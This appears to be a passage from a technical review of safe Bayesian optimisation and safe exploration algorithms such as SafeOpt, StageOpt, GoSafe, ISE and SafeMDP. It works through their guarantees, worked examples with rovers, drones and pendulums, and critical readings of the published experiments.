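|R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings the agent could certify with perfect measurements. It matters because, in the worst case, the safe set grows by one setting at a time. The tolerance ε is squared, so halving it multiplies the required number of measurements by at least four. C₁ increases with the noise and is close to 8σ² when the noise is large. β sets the width of the intervals, and wider intervals take more measurements to narrow. γ accounts for how much there is to learn about the function. Both β and γ grow with t, but on a finite set of settings t eventually outgrows their product, so t* is finite.

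The bound t* can still be enormous. For the five cells with L = 1, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, a GP that treats the cells as unrelated, each with a variance of 1, gives g a squared norm of about 12.25. The width formula that Sui and colleagues used in 2015 then gives a t* of about 12 trillion measurements, and the narrower width of Chowdhury and Gopalan gives about one million. By comparison, intervals of two standard deviations would shrink to ±0.25 after about 64 readings per cell. The theorem therefore shows that the search ends, but its bound is too loose for planning how many measurements to take.

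### Why it holds

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct at once, and the certification rule then never admits an unsafe setting. The seed is safe by assumption, and each later setting is safe because the lower bound used to certify it is correct: g(x′) is at least l(x′).

The proof that SafeOpt finds a good setting divides the run into stages during which the safe set does not change. No new maximisers or expanders can appear during a stage, because confidence intervals only shrink. SafeOpt always measures the maximiser or expander with the widest interval. Because the total information gained from measurements is bounded, this width falls below ε after at most about C₁βγ/ε² measurements.

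Suppose all expanders have intervals narrower than ε, and one more step of R_ε would add some setting x. Then there is a certified x′ with g(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound on g(x′) is at least g(x′), so x′ is an expander and its interval is narrower than ε. The lower bound is therefore above g(x′) − ε, so SafeOpt can certify x. Thus the safe set either grows or already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀).

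Each time the safe set grows, it gains at least one setting, and SafeOpt certifies nothing outside R̄₀(S₀) while the intervals are correct, so there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 stages. This accounts for that factor in the bound. The best certified setting is always a possible maximiser. Once its interval is narrower than ε, its lower bound is within ε of its true value, and SafeOpt returns a setting whose lower bound is at least as high.

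### Tests on synthetic functions, films and stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB, from Srinivas and colleagues, always tests the setting with the highest upper bound and ignores safety. Safe-UCB does the same but only within the certified set, so it does not choose tests to expand that set.

For the synthetic test, they drew 100 random functions from a GP with a Gaussian kernel on a 50 by 50 grid, and started from 100 random safe seeds for each function. They estimated L from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same GP. After 100 measurements, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never measured low-valued points at the edge of the safe set. Both algorithms very rarely tested a point with a value below the threshold. GP-UCB found values better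 than any in the reachable set, but made many unsafe tests. These conditions suited SafeOpt because the functions came from the same GP that it used.

The film test used the MovieLens-100k data, with ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers learned from a training group of users, and set the threshold at the mean of all ratings. For each test user, an algorithm ran for 300 rounds and could recommend only films that the user had rated. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation scored below it. All three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, which is easy on a scale with only five values, so this test is better evidence about safety than about the search for the best setting.

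The spinal stimulation data were recordings of the muscle activity that each electrode configuration produced in rats with spinal cord injuries. The kernel was fitted to 351 stimulations of 126 configurations. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. The average responses under SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very close, so SafeOpt's advantage over Safe-UCB is clearest on the synthetic functions. The real data mainly show the benefit of staying inside a certified set. A physician with a new patient would not have such data to fit a kernel beforehand.

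### Flying without a Lipschitz constant

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied SafeOpt to a real drone and removed L because it was one more number to tune. This version certifies a setting when the lower end of the setting's own GP interval is at or above the threshold. Removing L also meant redefining expanders. To test whether a certified setting is an expander, the algorithm adds a hypothetical noiseless measurement equal to the setting's upper bound, recalculates the GP, and counts how many new settings it could certify. Checking every certified setting this way would be slow, so the algorithm checks only those with wider intervals than any possible maximiser, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander.

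The drone had to move 1 m sideways within five seconds. Two gains determined how strongly the controller reacted to position errors and to speed. The grid contained 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. The only safety condition was a minimum performance level, on the reasoning that an unstable controller performs badly. Starting from one poor but stable combination, the algorithm found a smooth and fast controller in 30 flights without testing any combination below that minimum. Ordinary GP-UCB would have started with an unstable combination. Berkenkamp and colleagues used intervals of two standard deviations, so the 30 safe flights support the practical method rather than the theorem.

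They also point out that the threshold must lie below the initial controller's performance. If the two are equal, the seed has no safety margin, and the algorithm cannot certify any of its neighbours as safe.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* shows that certifying by the GP intervals alone, without the Lipschitz constant L, is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that b has its proven value. But it is difficult to prove that this version explores the whole reachable set. Sui and colleagues proved convergence for their variant, which uses both the Lipschitz rule and the intervals, but its bound uses the total number of settings instead of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. The LoSBO algorithm, from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, keeps the Lipschitz constant and drops the GP from the safety check.

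### Several constraints at once

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* also separates safety from performance. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-MC ("multiple constraints"), maximises one unknown function while keeping several others above their thresholds. For a robot, one of the constrained functions might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial.

In SafeOpt-MC, a setting must pass the certification rule for every constraint, but the bounds for different constraints may come from different certified settings. The possible maximisers depend only on the performance function. An expander is a certified setting whose test could show that at least one new setting satisfies at least one constraint. The algorithm tests the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval for any function, and each test measures all the functions.

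The theorem keeps its earlier form, except that the information capacity now counts one measurement per function per test. With three constraints and a performance function, 100 tests count as 400 measurements. Comparing interval widths is a problem when the functions have different scales. If one function varies between 0 and 1,000 and another between 0 and 1, the first will nearly always have the widest interval. The paper suggests rescaling the data, or dividing each width by the amount its function is expected to vary.

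In another drone test, the algorithm tuned a non-linear controller to reduce its average position error. With the safety constraints, it expanded the region as far as it could and tested only safe combinations. Without them, it explored a larger region and eventually tested an unsafe combination.

SafeOpt-MC can also apply what it has learned in one situation to another, such as a different flying speed. To do this, it uses a kernel that measures the similarity between situations as well as between settings. The guarantee requires at least one certified setting in every situation that arises. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and query an expert.

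### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

Rescaling does not help when measurements of safety and performance come from different procedures. For example, a patient might first report how comfortable a stimulation is and only later take part in tests of how well it works. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the search into two phases. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only expanders, until their confidence intervals are narrow enough or the time allotted for expansion runs out. It then runs an ordinary optimiser, such as GP-UCB, inside the certified set.

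Separating expansion from optimisation also lets StageOpt use other kinds of feedback. Patients often find it easier to say which of two stimulations worked better than to score each one, and StageOpt can use an optimiser designed for such comparisons in its second phase. The theorem for expansion has the same form as SafeOpt's. A separate theorem for optimisation bounds how long the optimiser needs to come within a chosen distance of the best value in the certified set.

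In synthetic tests on a 25 by 25 grid, where the safety functions varied a tenth as much as the performance function, StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner. In a simpler comparison with a single safety function, the two did about equally well. Because StageOpt's first phase ignores performance, it may waste measurements certifying settings that a few performance measurements would have ruled out.

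The clinical test involved one patient with tetraplegia and 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose which contacts of a 32-channel electrode to use, and the patient tried to grip. The physicians were confident that StageOpt had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and it never chose an unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

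This is the most impressive application of the method, but the comparison with the physicians is weaker than it looks. The model assumes that the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not improve over time. Rehabilitation aims to improve both, so some of the gain late in the ten weeks may have come from recovery rather than better stimulation patterns.

### Reaching a separate safe region

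SafeOpt cannot reach a safe island because it treats each test as a single event whose outcome is either safe or unsafe. A controller on a physical machine usually fails gradually, so somebody watching may have time to stop it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this time to test controllers that have not been certified as safe.

The GoSafe algorithm works with pairs of a controller and a starting state of the machine. A pair is safe if the machine stays within its limits throughout the resulting run. The search begins as ordinary SafeOpt, with the starting state fixed. When this yields nothing more, GoSafe also varies the starting state to learn the states from which each known controller can keep the machine safe. It tries controllers outside the certified set only after this step, and monitors the state continually during each trial. If the state reaches the border of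 the region from which a known controller can recover, GoSafe switches to that controller. If a trial finishes without a switch, it adds a new safe pair, and ordinary SafeOpt can then explore the safe region around that pair.

While the trial runs, the machine stays in states from which the agent has a known way to recover, even though the controller itself is untested. This is consistent with the argument that measurements alone cannot justify leaving the safe set.

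GoSafe's safety guarantee has the same form as that of SafeOpt-MC. Its guarantee of finding the best controller overall also requires that this controller never drive the machine to the border of the recoverable region that GoSafe can learn. Otherwise, the algorithm interrupts the controller every time and cannot certify it. The theory assumes continuous monitoring, but real sensors take readings at intervals, so the user has to add a margin that suits the speed of the machine.

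Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to balance upright. They learned two gains, with intervals of about 1.7 standard deviations. After 20 rounds of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 rounds of learning recoverable states, GoSafe began to try uncertified controllers. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than any in the first. The pole never fell. A standard method that only discourages violations found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

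GoSafe thus has fewer failures but takes more time, and on this pendulum the extra time produced only a small improvement. It also needs a machine that someone can start from many different states and rescue partway through a trial. Nobody can intervene partway through a painful electrical pulse, so in the stimulation problem that motivated SafeOpt, the agent remains confined to the region connected to its seed.

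## Choosing measurements without a Lipschitz constant

The drone version of SafeOpt needs no Lipschitz constant L, but it still measures whichever candidate has the widest interval. A wide interval means that g is uncertain at that point, although a measurement there may not settle whether any other point is safe.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes ISE, a method that estimates this second quantity directly and needs neither L nor a grid. In each round, ISE measures the certified point expected to reveal the most about the safety of some other point.

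### What takes over from L

Like the drone version of SafeOpt, ISE certifies a point x when μ(x) − bσ(x) ≥ h, and it always keeps the seed. The kernel and the width factor b determine how far from a measurement ISE can certify points. Suppose the GP starts with mean h and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and an exact measurement at x gives h + 1. At a point z whose kernel similarity to x is k, the GP then has mean h + k and standard deviation √(1 − k²), so ISE certifies z if k ≥ b√(1 − k²).

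For b = 2 this requires k ≥ 0.894, which a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ satisfies up to a distance of 0.47ℓ. A Lipschitz rule with L = 2.1/ℓ would certify points up to the same distance. For b = 5.1, one of the proven widths calculated earlier, the distance falls to 0.19ℓ, the same as for a Lipschitz rule with L = 5.1/ℓ.

The user therefore has one fewer number to choose, but the remaining ones matter more. If the true function varies faster than the kernel implies, ISE can certify unsafe points, just as SafeOpt can when L is too small. ISE's joint guarantee uses the b from Chowdhury and Gopalan, so it requires the right kernel and a valid bound on the RKHS norm, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. The LoSBO algorithm instead keeps L and drops the norm bound.

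### How much a measurement reveals

For every point z, let Ψ(z) be 1 if g(z) ≥ h and 0 otherwise. This indicator records only whether z is safe, not by how much. Write r = (μ(z) − h)/σ(z) for the number of standard deviations between the GP's best guess and the threshold. Under the GP, the probability that z is unsafe is p = Φ(−r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *entropy* of the indicator measures how uncertain its value is:

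H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, when z is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and it approaches zero as the GP becomes sure either way. The *mutual information* between a measurement y at x and the indicator at z is the amount by which the measurement reduces this entropy on average:

I = H[Ψ(z)] − E_y H[Ψ(z) | x, y].

The average E_y runs over all the readings that the GP considers possible, because ISE has to choose x before it sees the reading.

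With the exact entropy, this average has no closed formula. ISE therefore uses the approximation

H[Ψ(z)] ≈ ln 2 · exp(−r² / (π ln 2)).

With h = 0, as in the paper, r is simply μ/σ. At r = 2, the approximation gives 0.110, against an exact value of 0.109. At r = 1 the two values are 0.438 and 0.437, and at r = 3 they are 0.0111 and 0.0103. The average then has an exact solution, and the mutual information becomes

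Î = ln 2 · [exp(−cr²) − √((1 − q)/(1 − q + 2cq)) · exp(−cr²/(1 − q + 2cq))],

where c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459 and

q = ρ² σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + λ).

Here ρ is the correlation between g(x) and g(z) given the data so far, λ is the noise variance, and q is the fraction of the variance at z that a measurement at x would remove. ISE searches over all certified x and all z in the domain, and measures at the x from the pair with the largest Î.

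The earlier rover example, with a limit of 25° and b = 2, shows which squares this rule favours. A reading of 10° on the rover's own square was enough to certify the next one. Here those two squares are numbered 0 and 1 in a longer row, and the kernel is Gaussian. For square 2, the GP predicts a slope of 15.3° with a standard deviation of 7.6°, so the interval reaches 30.4° and the square stays uncertified. Its chance of being unsafe is about 10%, and its entropy is 0.324.

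Measuring square 1 would remove 83% of the variance at square 2 and lower the entropy there by 0.194 on average. Measuring square 0 again would lower it by only 0.0006. If the rover could test any certified square, ISE would choose square 1. Measuring square 1 would also lower the entropy at square 3 by 0.183, although a single measurement is unlikely to certify a square that far away.

SafeOpt would probably choose square 1 too, since its slope is much more uncertain than that of square 0. The two rules differ more when the measurement noise varies from place to place. Suppose two certified points both have a variance of 1, but the noise variance is 0.05 at the first and 0.5 at the second. One reading at the first point reduces its variance to 0.048, while the second point needs ten readings to reach the same variance. A rule based only on σ ranks the two points equally at the start, whereas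 q accounts for the noise directly and is lower at the second point.

### What the 2022 theorem proves

ISE's safety guarantee, like SafeOpt's, follows from the proven intervals. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper concerns exploration instead. Suppose that from some round n̂ onwards the certified set gains no new points, and that |μ(x)| stays below some number M on that set, with h = 0. Then for every ε > 0 there is a finite number N_ε such that σ²(x) ≤ ε at every certified x from round n̂ + N_ε onwards. N_ε is the smallest N for which

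C γ_N / N ≤ φ(ε), with C = ln 2 / (λ ln(1 + 1/λ)) and

φ(v) = ln 2 · exp(−cM²/v) · [1 − √(λ/(λ + 2cv))].

The proof relies on z being free to lie anywhere, including at x itself. If some certified point kept a large variance, measuring it would reveal at least a minimum amount about its own safety, and ISE always chooses a measurement that reveals at least as much. But a measurement at x reveals at most ln 2 · σ²(x)/λ, and the information capacity γ limits the sum of these variances over the run. The most that any measurement can reveal therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the largest variance in the certified set.

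This result is weaker than SafeOpt's, which refers to a reachable region defined in advance, because Theorem 1 defines no such region. The certified set may keep growing forever, and if it stops, the theorem does not guarantee that it covers everything within reach. The theorem only rules out the case where the set stops growing while ISE leaves part of it poorly measured, although better knowledge of that part might have allowed expansion. The paper's conclusion describes the result as reducing uncertainty in "the largest reachable safe set", which is more than the theorem proves. The theoretical section makes a narrower claim and leaves a result like SafeOpt's to future work. Such a result is difficult because the GP's generalisation depends on the noisy readings of each run, so it does not supply a fixed target as L does.

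The bound on the number of rounds can also be very large because of the exponential in φ. For M = 1 and λ = 0.05, it is about 1,600γ rounds to reduce the variance to 0.1 and about 230,000γ to reduce it to 0.05. Halving the variance would only roughly double SafeOpt's bound. A point with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05 is 4.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so it is almost certainly safe and there is almost no reason for ISE to measure it. Much of the bound therefore comes from points that matter little for expansion.

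### A reachable set without L

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines the missing target, the largest safe set reachable from the seed. In this definition, a GP is well behaved if its intervals have contained the true values at every point throughout the run. A further point belongs to the one-step expansion R_ε(S) of a set S if it would be certified by every well-behaved GP, whatever data produced it, whose intervals on S extend at most ε on either side of μ. Repeating this expansion from the seed gives the target set. Because every such GP must certify a point, including GPs with unlucky readings, this set may be much smaller than the region a typical run certifies.

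Their first theorem is that, on a finite domain with N_S safe points, ISE certifies the whole reachable set within N_S · N_ε rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor N_S appears, as in SafeOpt's bound, because the set may grow by only one point at a time. The formula for N_ε resembles the earlier one but also includes b.

The same paper adds an objective f, separate from the safety value. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates both the ISE score for each certified x and the information that a measurement at x would give about the highest value of f (max-value entropy search). ISE-BO measures the point with the highest score of either kind. Neither score would work well alone, because the ISE score would keep favoring points at the border long after the best setting is clear, while the other would stop favoring points there once the optimum seems to lie elsewhere, even if a better region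 lies just beyond the border.

A second theorem shows that ISE-BO converges. After N_S · N_ε rounds, the certified set contains the best setting in the reachable set, and after (N_S + 1) · N_ε rounds, the standard deviation there is at most ε. The theorem covers a simplified version of the second score that uses one fixed guess of the highest value. This guess must exceed the GP's mean at every certified point in every round.

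N_ε may not exist for every ε, although the theorems suggest that it does. It always exists when b is constant, but a constant b loses the joint safety guarantee. The b for which safety is proven grows with the number of measurements n, and for this case Bottero and colleagues give a plotted example in an appendix headed "Proofs - Not polished". Their proof sets M = 2b, so the lower bound on the information gain contains the factor exp(−4cb²/v), where v is the variance they want to reach. On a finite grid, b² grows in proportion to ln n, and v has to shrink as b grows. The factor therefore falls faster than any power of 1/n, and for small ε the condition that defines N_ε fails at every n. ISE may still converge, but this argument does not establish that for every ε.

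### Tests against StageOpt

The 2022 paper compares ISE mainly with the expansion phase of StageOpt. Like ISE, StageOpt here certifies points by their GP intervals, and it uses L only to pick expanders. The tests therefore compare ways of choosing measurements, and a wrong L can waste measurements but cannot cause false certifications. All tests use b = 2.

The first test used 100 random functions from a two-dimensional GP, with 100 measurements on each. ISE expanded the certified set at least as fast as StageOpt with any of the tested values of L, and about as fast as the drone version of SafeOpt. StageOpt's speed varied greatly with L. The square domain was 50 length scales wide, so 100 measurements could explore only a small part of it, and the test mainly shows early progress. In a further test with a length scale 16 times as long, ISE and the StageOpt-like methods ended with the same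 safe set.

In the appendix table for the first test, the five methods have average violation rates between 0.01% and 0.05%, or one to five unsafe measurements out of 10,000 per method. The rates are similar because all five methods certify points in the same way.

A second test used the function g(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05, with a threshold of 0 and a seed at x = 0. Every point is safe, but the margin shrinks towards 0.05 as x increases. A good method should certify the left side quickly and then work along the right. StageOpt did worse than ISE both when L was too high and when it was too low. If L is low, almost every certified point counts as an expander, so StageOpt measures on the left, where new measurements are unlikely to enlarge the safe set. If L is high, no expanders remain once the estimate on the right comes close to the threshold.

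Even a well-tuned Lipschitz constant L suits this function badly. The slope is 7.4 at x = −2 and 0.14 at x = 2, and a valid L has to cover the steepest part of the domain, so it is more than 50 times larger than it needs to be at x = 2. The GP's intervals can be narrow in one place and wide in another, so ISE has an advantage that StageOpt could not gain from better tuning of L.

Neither of two simulated control problems showed an advantage for ISE over StageOpt. In the first, ISE varied two gains of a controller for an inverted pendulum and had to keep the angular velocity within 0.5 radians per second. It eventually certified the full safe set in the run the paper shows, but the paper reports no comparison with StageOpt on this problem. The second problem was to balance a pole on a cart, with three gains and a limit of 0.28 radians on the pole's angle. Over 100 runs, ISE and StageOpt found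 the full safe set about equally fast.

The cart-pole test also had the most violations, at 5.5% of measurements for ISE and 5.0% for StageOpt. If the GP had described the safety function correctly, b = 2 would have kept the rate below 2.3%. Both methods exceeded this limit by a similar amount, which suggests that the problem was a poor model rather than a poor choice of measurements. The excess also shows that the rates of 0.01% to 0.05% on functions drawn from the GP are a poor guide to the rates on other functions.

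### More dimensions and uneven noise

A grid becomes unmanageable as the number of settings grows. With 20 values for each of five settings, SafeOpt would have to track 3.2 million combinations. ISE does not need a grid, but it has to search for x and z together, so a problem with five settings requires a ten-dimensional search. That search can get stuck at a local optimum, so ISE restarts it from several points.

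On a five-dimensional test function, the certified set grew steadily. In this test and the larger ones, ISE searched only along randomly chosen lines, an idea from *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*.

In nine and ten dimensions, the test function had two equally high peaks on opposite sides of the seed. The noise variance was 0.05 in one half of the domain and 0.5 in the other. Over 70 runs, ISE reached regions with higher values than the StageOpt-like methods, which stayed closer to the seed. This is ISE's clearest success, but the method required the two noise levels as input. Bottero and colleagues obtained a similar result for ISE-BO against SafeOpt in four and six dimensions.

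When the noise was the same everywhere, their other comparisons were closer. ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well on 50 pairs of random functions and on a simulated Furuta pendulum. ISE-BO did better on a one-dimensional function whose highest peak was above 18. To reach that peak, a method had to cross a long stretch where the function was only about 0.7 above the threshold, and SafeOpt made good progress there only with a suitable L.

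In the table of violations for the random functions, ISE-BO and SafeOpt both have a value of 0.001, and a version of max-value entropy search with no safety restriction has 0.379. The table labels these values as percentages, but they are more likely fractions (0.1% and 38%), because an unrestricted search is unlikely to violate the limit in only 0.4% of its measurements.

### Learning about many points at once

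ISE scores a measurement by how much it reveals about one other point. *Transductive Active Learning* generalises this to a set of target points. The user specifies a *sample space*, where the agent may measure, and a *target space*, where it wants to learn the function. For safe optimisation, the sample space is the certified set. The target space contains every point that might still be both safe and optimal, including points the agent cannot test yet.

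The paper has two rules for choosing the next measurement. ITL minimises the joint entropy of the function values in the target space, and VTL minimises the sum of their variances. Both reduce uncertainty about the values themselves, whereas ISE reduces uncertainty only about whether a value is above or below the threshold. Because the target space excludes points that cannot be the best, ITL and VTL do not need a separate score for optimisation.

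Measurements inside the certified set cannot remove all the uncertainty outside it. What remains after perfect knowledge of g on a set S is the *irreducible uncertainty* η_S(z), expressed here as a standard deviation. In the rover example, exact slopes for squares 0 and 1 would still leave square 2 with a standard deviation of 2.6°. *Transductive Active Learning* proves that under ITL and VTL, when measurements have suitably diminishing returns, the variance at each target point approaches this floor:

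σ²(z) ≤ η_S²(z) + C γ_{A,S}(n)/√n,

where C is a constant and γ_{A,S}(n) is the most that n measurements in S can reveal about the target space A. A smaller target space makes γ_{A,S} smaller and the approach faster.

The floor also leads to a definition of the reachable set that is easier to apply. Starting from S, the agent can add z if

g(z) − b(η_S(z) + ε) ≥ h.

For square 2, with ε close to zero, the slope has to be below about 19.9° if b = 2 and below 12.0° if b = 5.1. A steeper square may be safe, but the rover cannot certify that from squares 0 and 1, however often it measures them. The paper's theorem guarantees safety throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ and, if the reducible part of the uncertainty shrinks to zero, a setting within ε of the best in the reachable set after finitely many rounds.

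In tests on two synthetic functions and a simulated quadcopter, ITL and VTL did as well as or better than SafeOpt, even when SafeOpt had the true Lipschitz constants. ISE did poorly on the two-dimensional function because it does not use the objective, but it was designed to map the safe region rather than to optimise. ISE-BO is a fairer comparison, and it did not beat ITL or VTL on any of the three tasks. This may be because ISE-BO scores expansion separately, and so enlarges the certified set even towards points that cannot be the best.

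ITL is less focused than this suggests. Points whose safety the agent can never determine stay in the target space, because the agent cannot rule out a high value there either. These points usually surround the safe region, so ITL also takes measurements in all directions. Weighting the target points by how likely they are to be the best reduces this problem.

Certifying safety through the kernel can also overcome a limit of SafeOpt, which can never cross an unsafe stretch between two safe regions. *Transductive Active Learning* demonstrates this on a function with three safe regions. Parts of two were known at the start, and within 100 measurements ITL found the third, while SafeOpt did not. ITL succeeded because its kernel contained a sine transform that linked distant points, so measurements in the known regions were informative about the unknown one. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel,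 similarity fades with distance, so measurements on one side of a wide unsafe stretch barely reduce the uncertainty on the other.

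## Moving between states without getting trapped

SafeOpt and ISE can test any certified point next, however far it is from the last one. But a rover has to drive to each square it measures. Every square on the way must also be safe, and some squares are safe to stand on but impossible to leave safely. Turchetta and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this situation with the SafeMDP algorithm.

SafeMDP works on an MDP with finitely many states. It assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and that every move succeeds, so only the safety value g is unknown. The agent can take a noisy reading of g at its current state, and it usually makes many moves between readings. The agent's task is to map the region where it can move safely, and it ignores reward.

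### Three conditions for entering a state

Let V be the set of states the agent may already visit. V starts as the safe seed. A new state s joins V if it meets three conditions.

The state s must be in S, the set of states certified by applying SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule to the lower bounds of the states in V. It must also be reachable, meaning that a single action leads to it from some state in V, and returnable, meaning that the agent can get from s back to V through certified states only.

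The first two conditions are easy to check. For the third, SafeMDP uses the operator

Ret(S, V) = V ∪ {s in S : some action leads from s into V}.

Applying the operator once adds the certified states that can reach V in one move. Applying it again to the enlarged set adds those that need two moves, and so on until the set stops growing. This takes at most as many passes as there are states, because a shortest path back to V never visits a state twice.

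The idea of a way back comes from Moldovan and Abbeel, who give the example of a skier avoiding a valley that has no lift. Even an agent that is always in a safe state needs a way back, for two reasons. If it has to keep moving and every action leads to an uncertified state, its next move may be unsafe. If it can stay where it is for ever, it comes to no harm, but it will never measure anything else.

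Only the first of these reasons concerns safety. If mapping the whole region were not a goal, the agent could enter a safe valley and never leave, as long as it always had a certified next move. Under SafeMDP, the agent never enters a valley it cannot drive back out of, however large and safe the valley is.

Later work on robots also uses the return condition. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) describes an algorithm that explores only where the robot can always return to a known safe region.

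### A safe square below a drop

Suppose a rover must stay within radio range of its base. The safety value g is the signal strength above the minimum it needs, so h = 0. There are six squares, each one metre wide, and the arrows show the possible moves:

```
A <-> B <-> C
^           |
|           |
v           v
D <-> E <-> F
```

A, B and C lie along a ledge. The rover can take a ramp between A and D in both directions, but it can only go down the drop from C to F. It cannot move directly between B and E. The signal changes by at most 1 per metre, so L = 1.

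The rover starts with V = {A, B, C}, where the lower bounds are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. The certification rule gives F a lower bound of 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so F is certified. D and E are not, because their best lower bounds are negative. The rover can reach F by dropping from C, but the only move from F leads to E, so the return operator does not add F and the rover has to stay on the ledge. A stronger signal at F would change this only if it also helped to certify a way out.

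Now suppose further readings raise the lower bounds at A and B to 1.2 and 1.3. This certifies D and E. The first pass of the return operator adds D, the second adds E and the third adds F. D and F are also one move from the ledge, so both join V. E is two moves away, so it can't join until the next round.

The rover may now take the drop. Its way back leads through E, which is certified but not yet in V, so SafeMDP has to plan routes through the whole certified set S. Turchetta and colleagues' pseudocode does this, but their text describes a search within V, which would find no way out of F.

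If the true signal values were instead 1.2 at A and C and 0.9 at B and D, the rover could never use this loop. It could not certify E even with perfect readings from these four squares, because 0.9 − 1 is negative and A and C are too far away. The rover would have to visit F to learn more about E, but it is not allowed to visit F until it has certified E. All six squares may be safe, but the rover cannot know that before taking the drop.

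### One round of the algorithm

The inputs are the states, the actions, the transition rule, the kernel, h, L and the seed. The user also chooses an accuracy ε. Each round goes as follows.

1. SafeMDP computes the GP's interval for every state and intersects it with the earlier intervals for that state.
2. It updates the certified set S, using the lower bounds of the states in V.
3. It updates V by adding the certified states that are reachable and returnable.
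4. It lists the expanders, which here are the states in V whose readings could certify a state outside S.
5. It picks the expander with the widest interval as its next target.
6. It finds the shortest path to the target through S with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, and the agent drives there.
7. The agent takes a reading at the target, and SafeMDP updates the GP.

The run ends when no expanders remain or when all of them have intervals no wider than ε.

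Taken literally, this stopping rule can end a run too early. In the six-square example, no uncertified squares remain after the second set of readings, so there are no expanders and the run ends before E has joined V. On a larger map, the rule could leave a wide area out of V, because V grows by only one move per round. The proof of completeness assumes that the sets keep updating. Repeating step 3 until V stops growing, before listing the expanders, would fix this without any extra readings.

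The rule for choosing a target does not account for distance. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that always going to the most uncertain expander can require long drives between readings, and one of their reviewers worried that a robot might travel back and forth between two distant ends of the map. In a similar setting, Bıyık and colleagues designed their algorithm to need few actions, and it does not require advance knowledge of where each action leads.

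### Why a safe path always exists

Step 6 would fail if the rover could not reach its target through certified states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that this never happens as long as the rover can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed.

The rover can always get from any state s in V to any other state s′ in V by returning to the seed, crossing it and driving out to s′. The return is possible because s had a certified path back to an earlier version of V when it joined. From there, a certified path leads to a still earlier version, and so on back to the seed. The outward trip is possible because s′ was reachable in one move from a state in an earlier version of V when it joined, that state was reachable in one move from a still earlier version, and so on back to the seed. Dijkstra's algorithm often finds a shorter route.

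SafeMDP intersects the intervals because the argument holds only if every old route remains certified. If it used only the latest interval, an unlucky reading could remove a square from the certified set and cut off the rover's way home.

SafeMDP uses the GP to determine which states are safe, and a separate, ordinary graph search to determine where the agent can go and come back from. Moldovan and Abbeel answered both questions together and had to solve a large linear program at every step. However, their method allows for moves with random outcomes, while SafeMDP's graph search relies on every move succeeding.

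### Safety that depends on the move

On a slope, the safety of a move often depends on its direction. A rover may roll down a bank that it could not climb. SafeMDP handles this by adding an *action-state* for every move. When the agent takes action a in state s, it first enters the action-state s_a, whose only move leads to the state that a would have reached. The safety value of s_a is the safety value of the move. The algorithm and the proofs stay the same because they apply to s_a as they do to any other state.

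The graph becomes larger, though. A map of 120 by 70 squares has 8,400 ordinary states, and adding a state for each of the 33,220 moves between neighbouring squares brings the total to 41,620.

In the Mars experiment, a move's safety value is the drop in height and the threshold is −0.47 m, so the same bank can be safe to descend but unsafe to climb. The list of possible moves does not account for height, so it includes moves between all neighbouring squares. A crater becomes a trap only because SafeMDP cannot certify the moves out of it as safe, so the rover has to learn where the traps are.

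Turchetta and colleagues fit the GP to heights and derive the safety values from it. For a move from s to s′, the difference in height has mean μ(s) − μ(s′) and variance

σ²(s) + σ²(s′) − 2 cov(s, s′),

where cov(s, s′) is the covariance of the two heights given the readings so far. The covariance is important because errors in neighbouring heights largely cancel. With the kernel from the experiment, each height has a standard deviation of 10 m before any readings, but the difference between two neighbouring heights has one of only 0.89 m.

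With intervals of 1.41 standard deviations, SafeMDP can certify a move that looks level only if the standard deviation is below about 0.33 m. One reading leaves it at 0.89 m, which is still too high. Readings on two neighbouring squares reduce it to about 0.22 m for the next square in the same line, because they show how the ground slopes in that direction.

The rover can then certify a predicted climb of up to about 0.15 m. It could certify a descent of any size, but before it enters the lower square it also needs a certified way back up. If the only way back is the way it came, the predicted descent must not exceed about 0.15 m either. The return condition therefore limits the rover at first to ground with a predicted slope of about 8° or less, although the limit is 25°.

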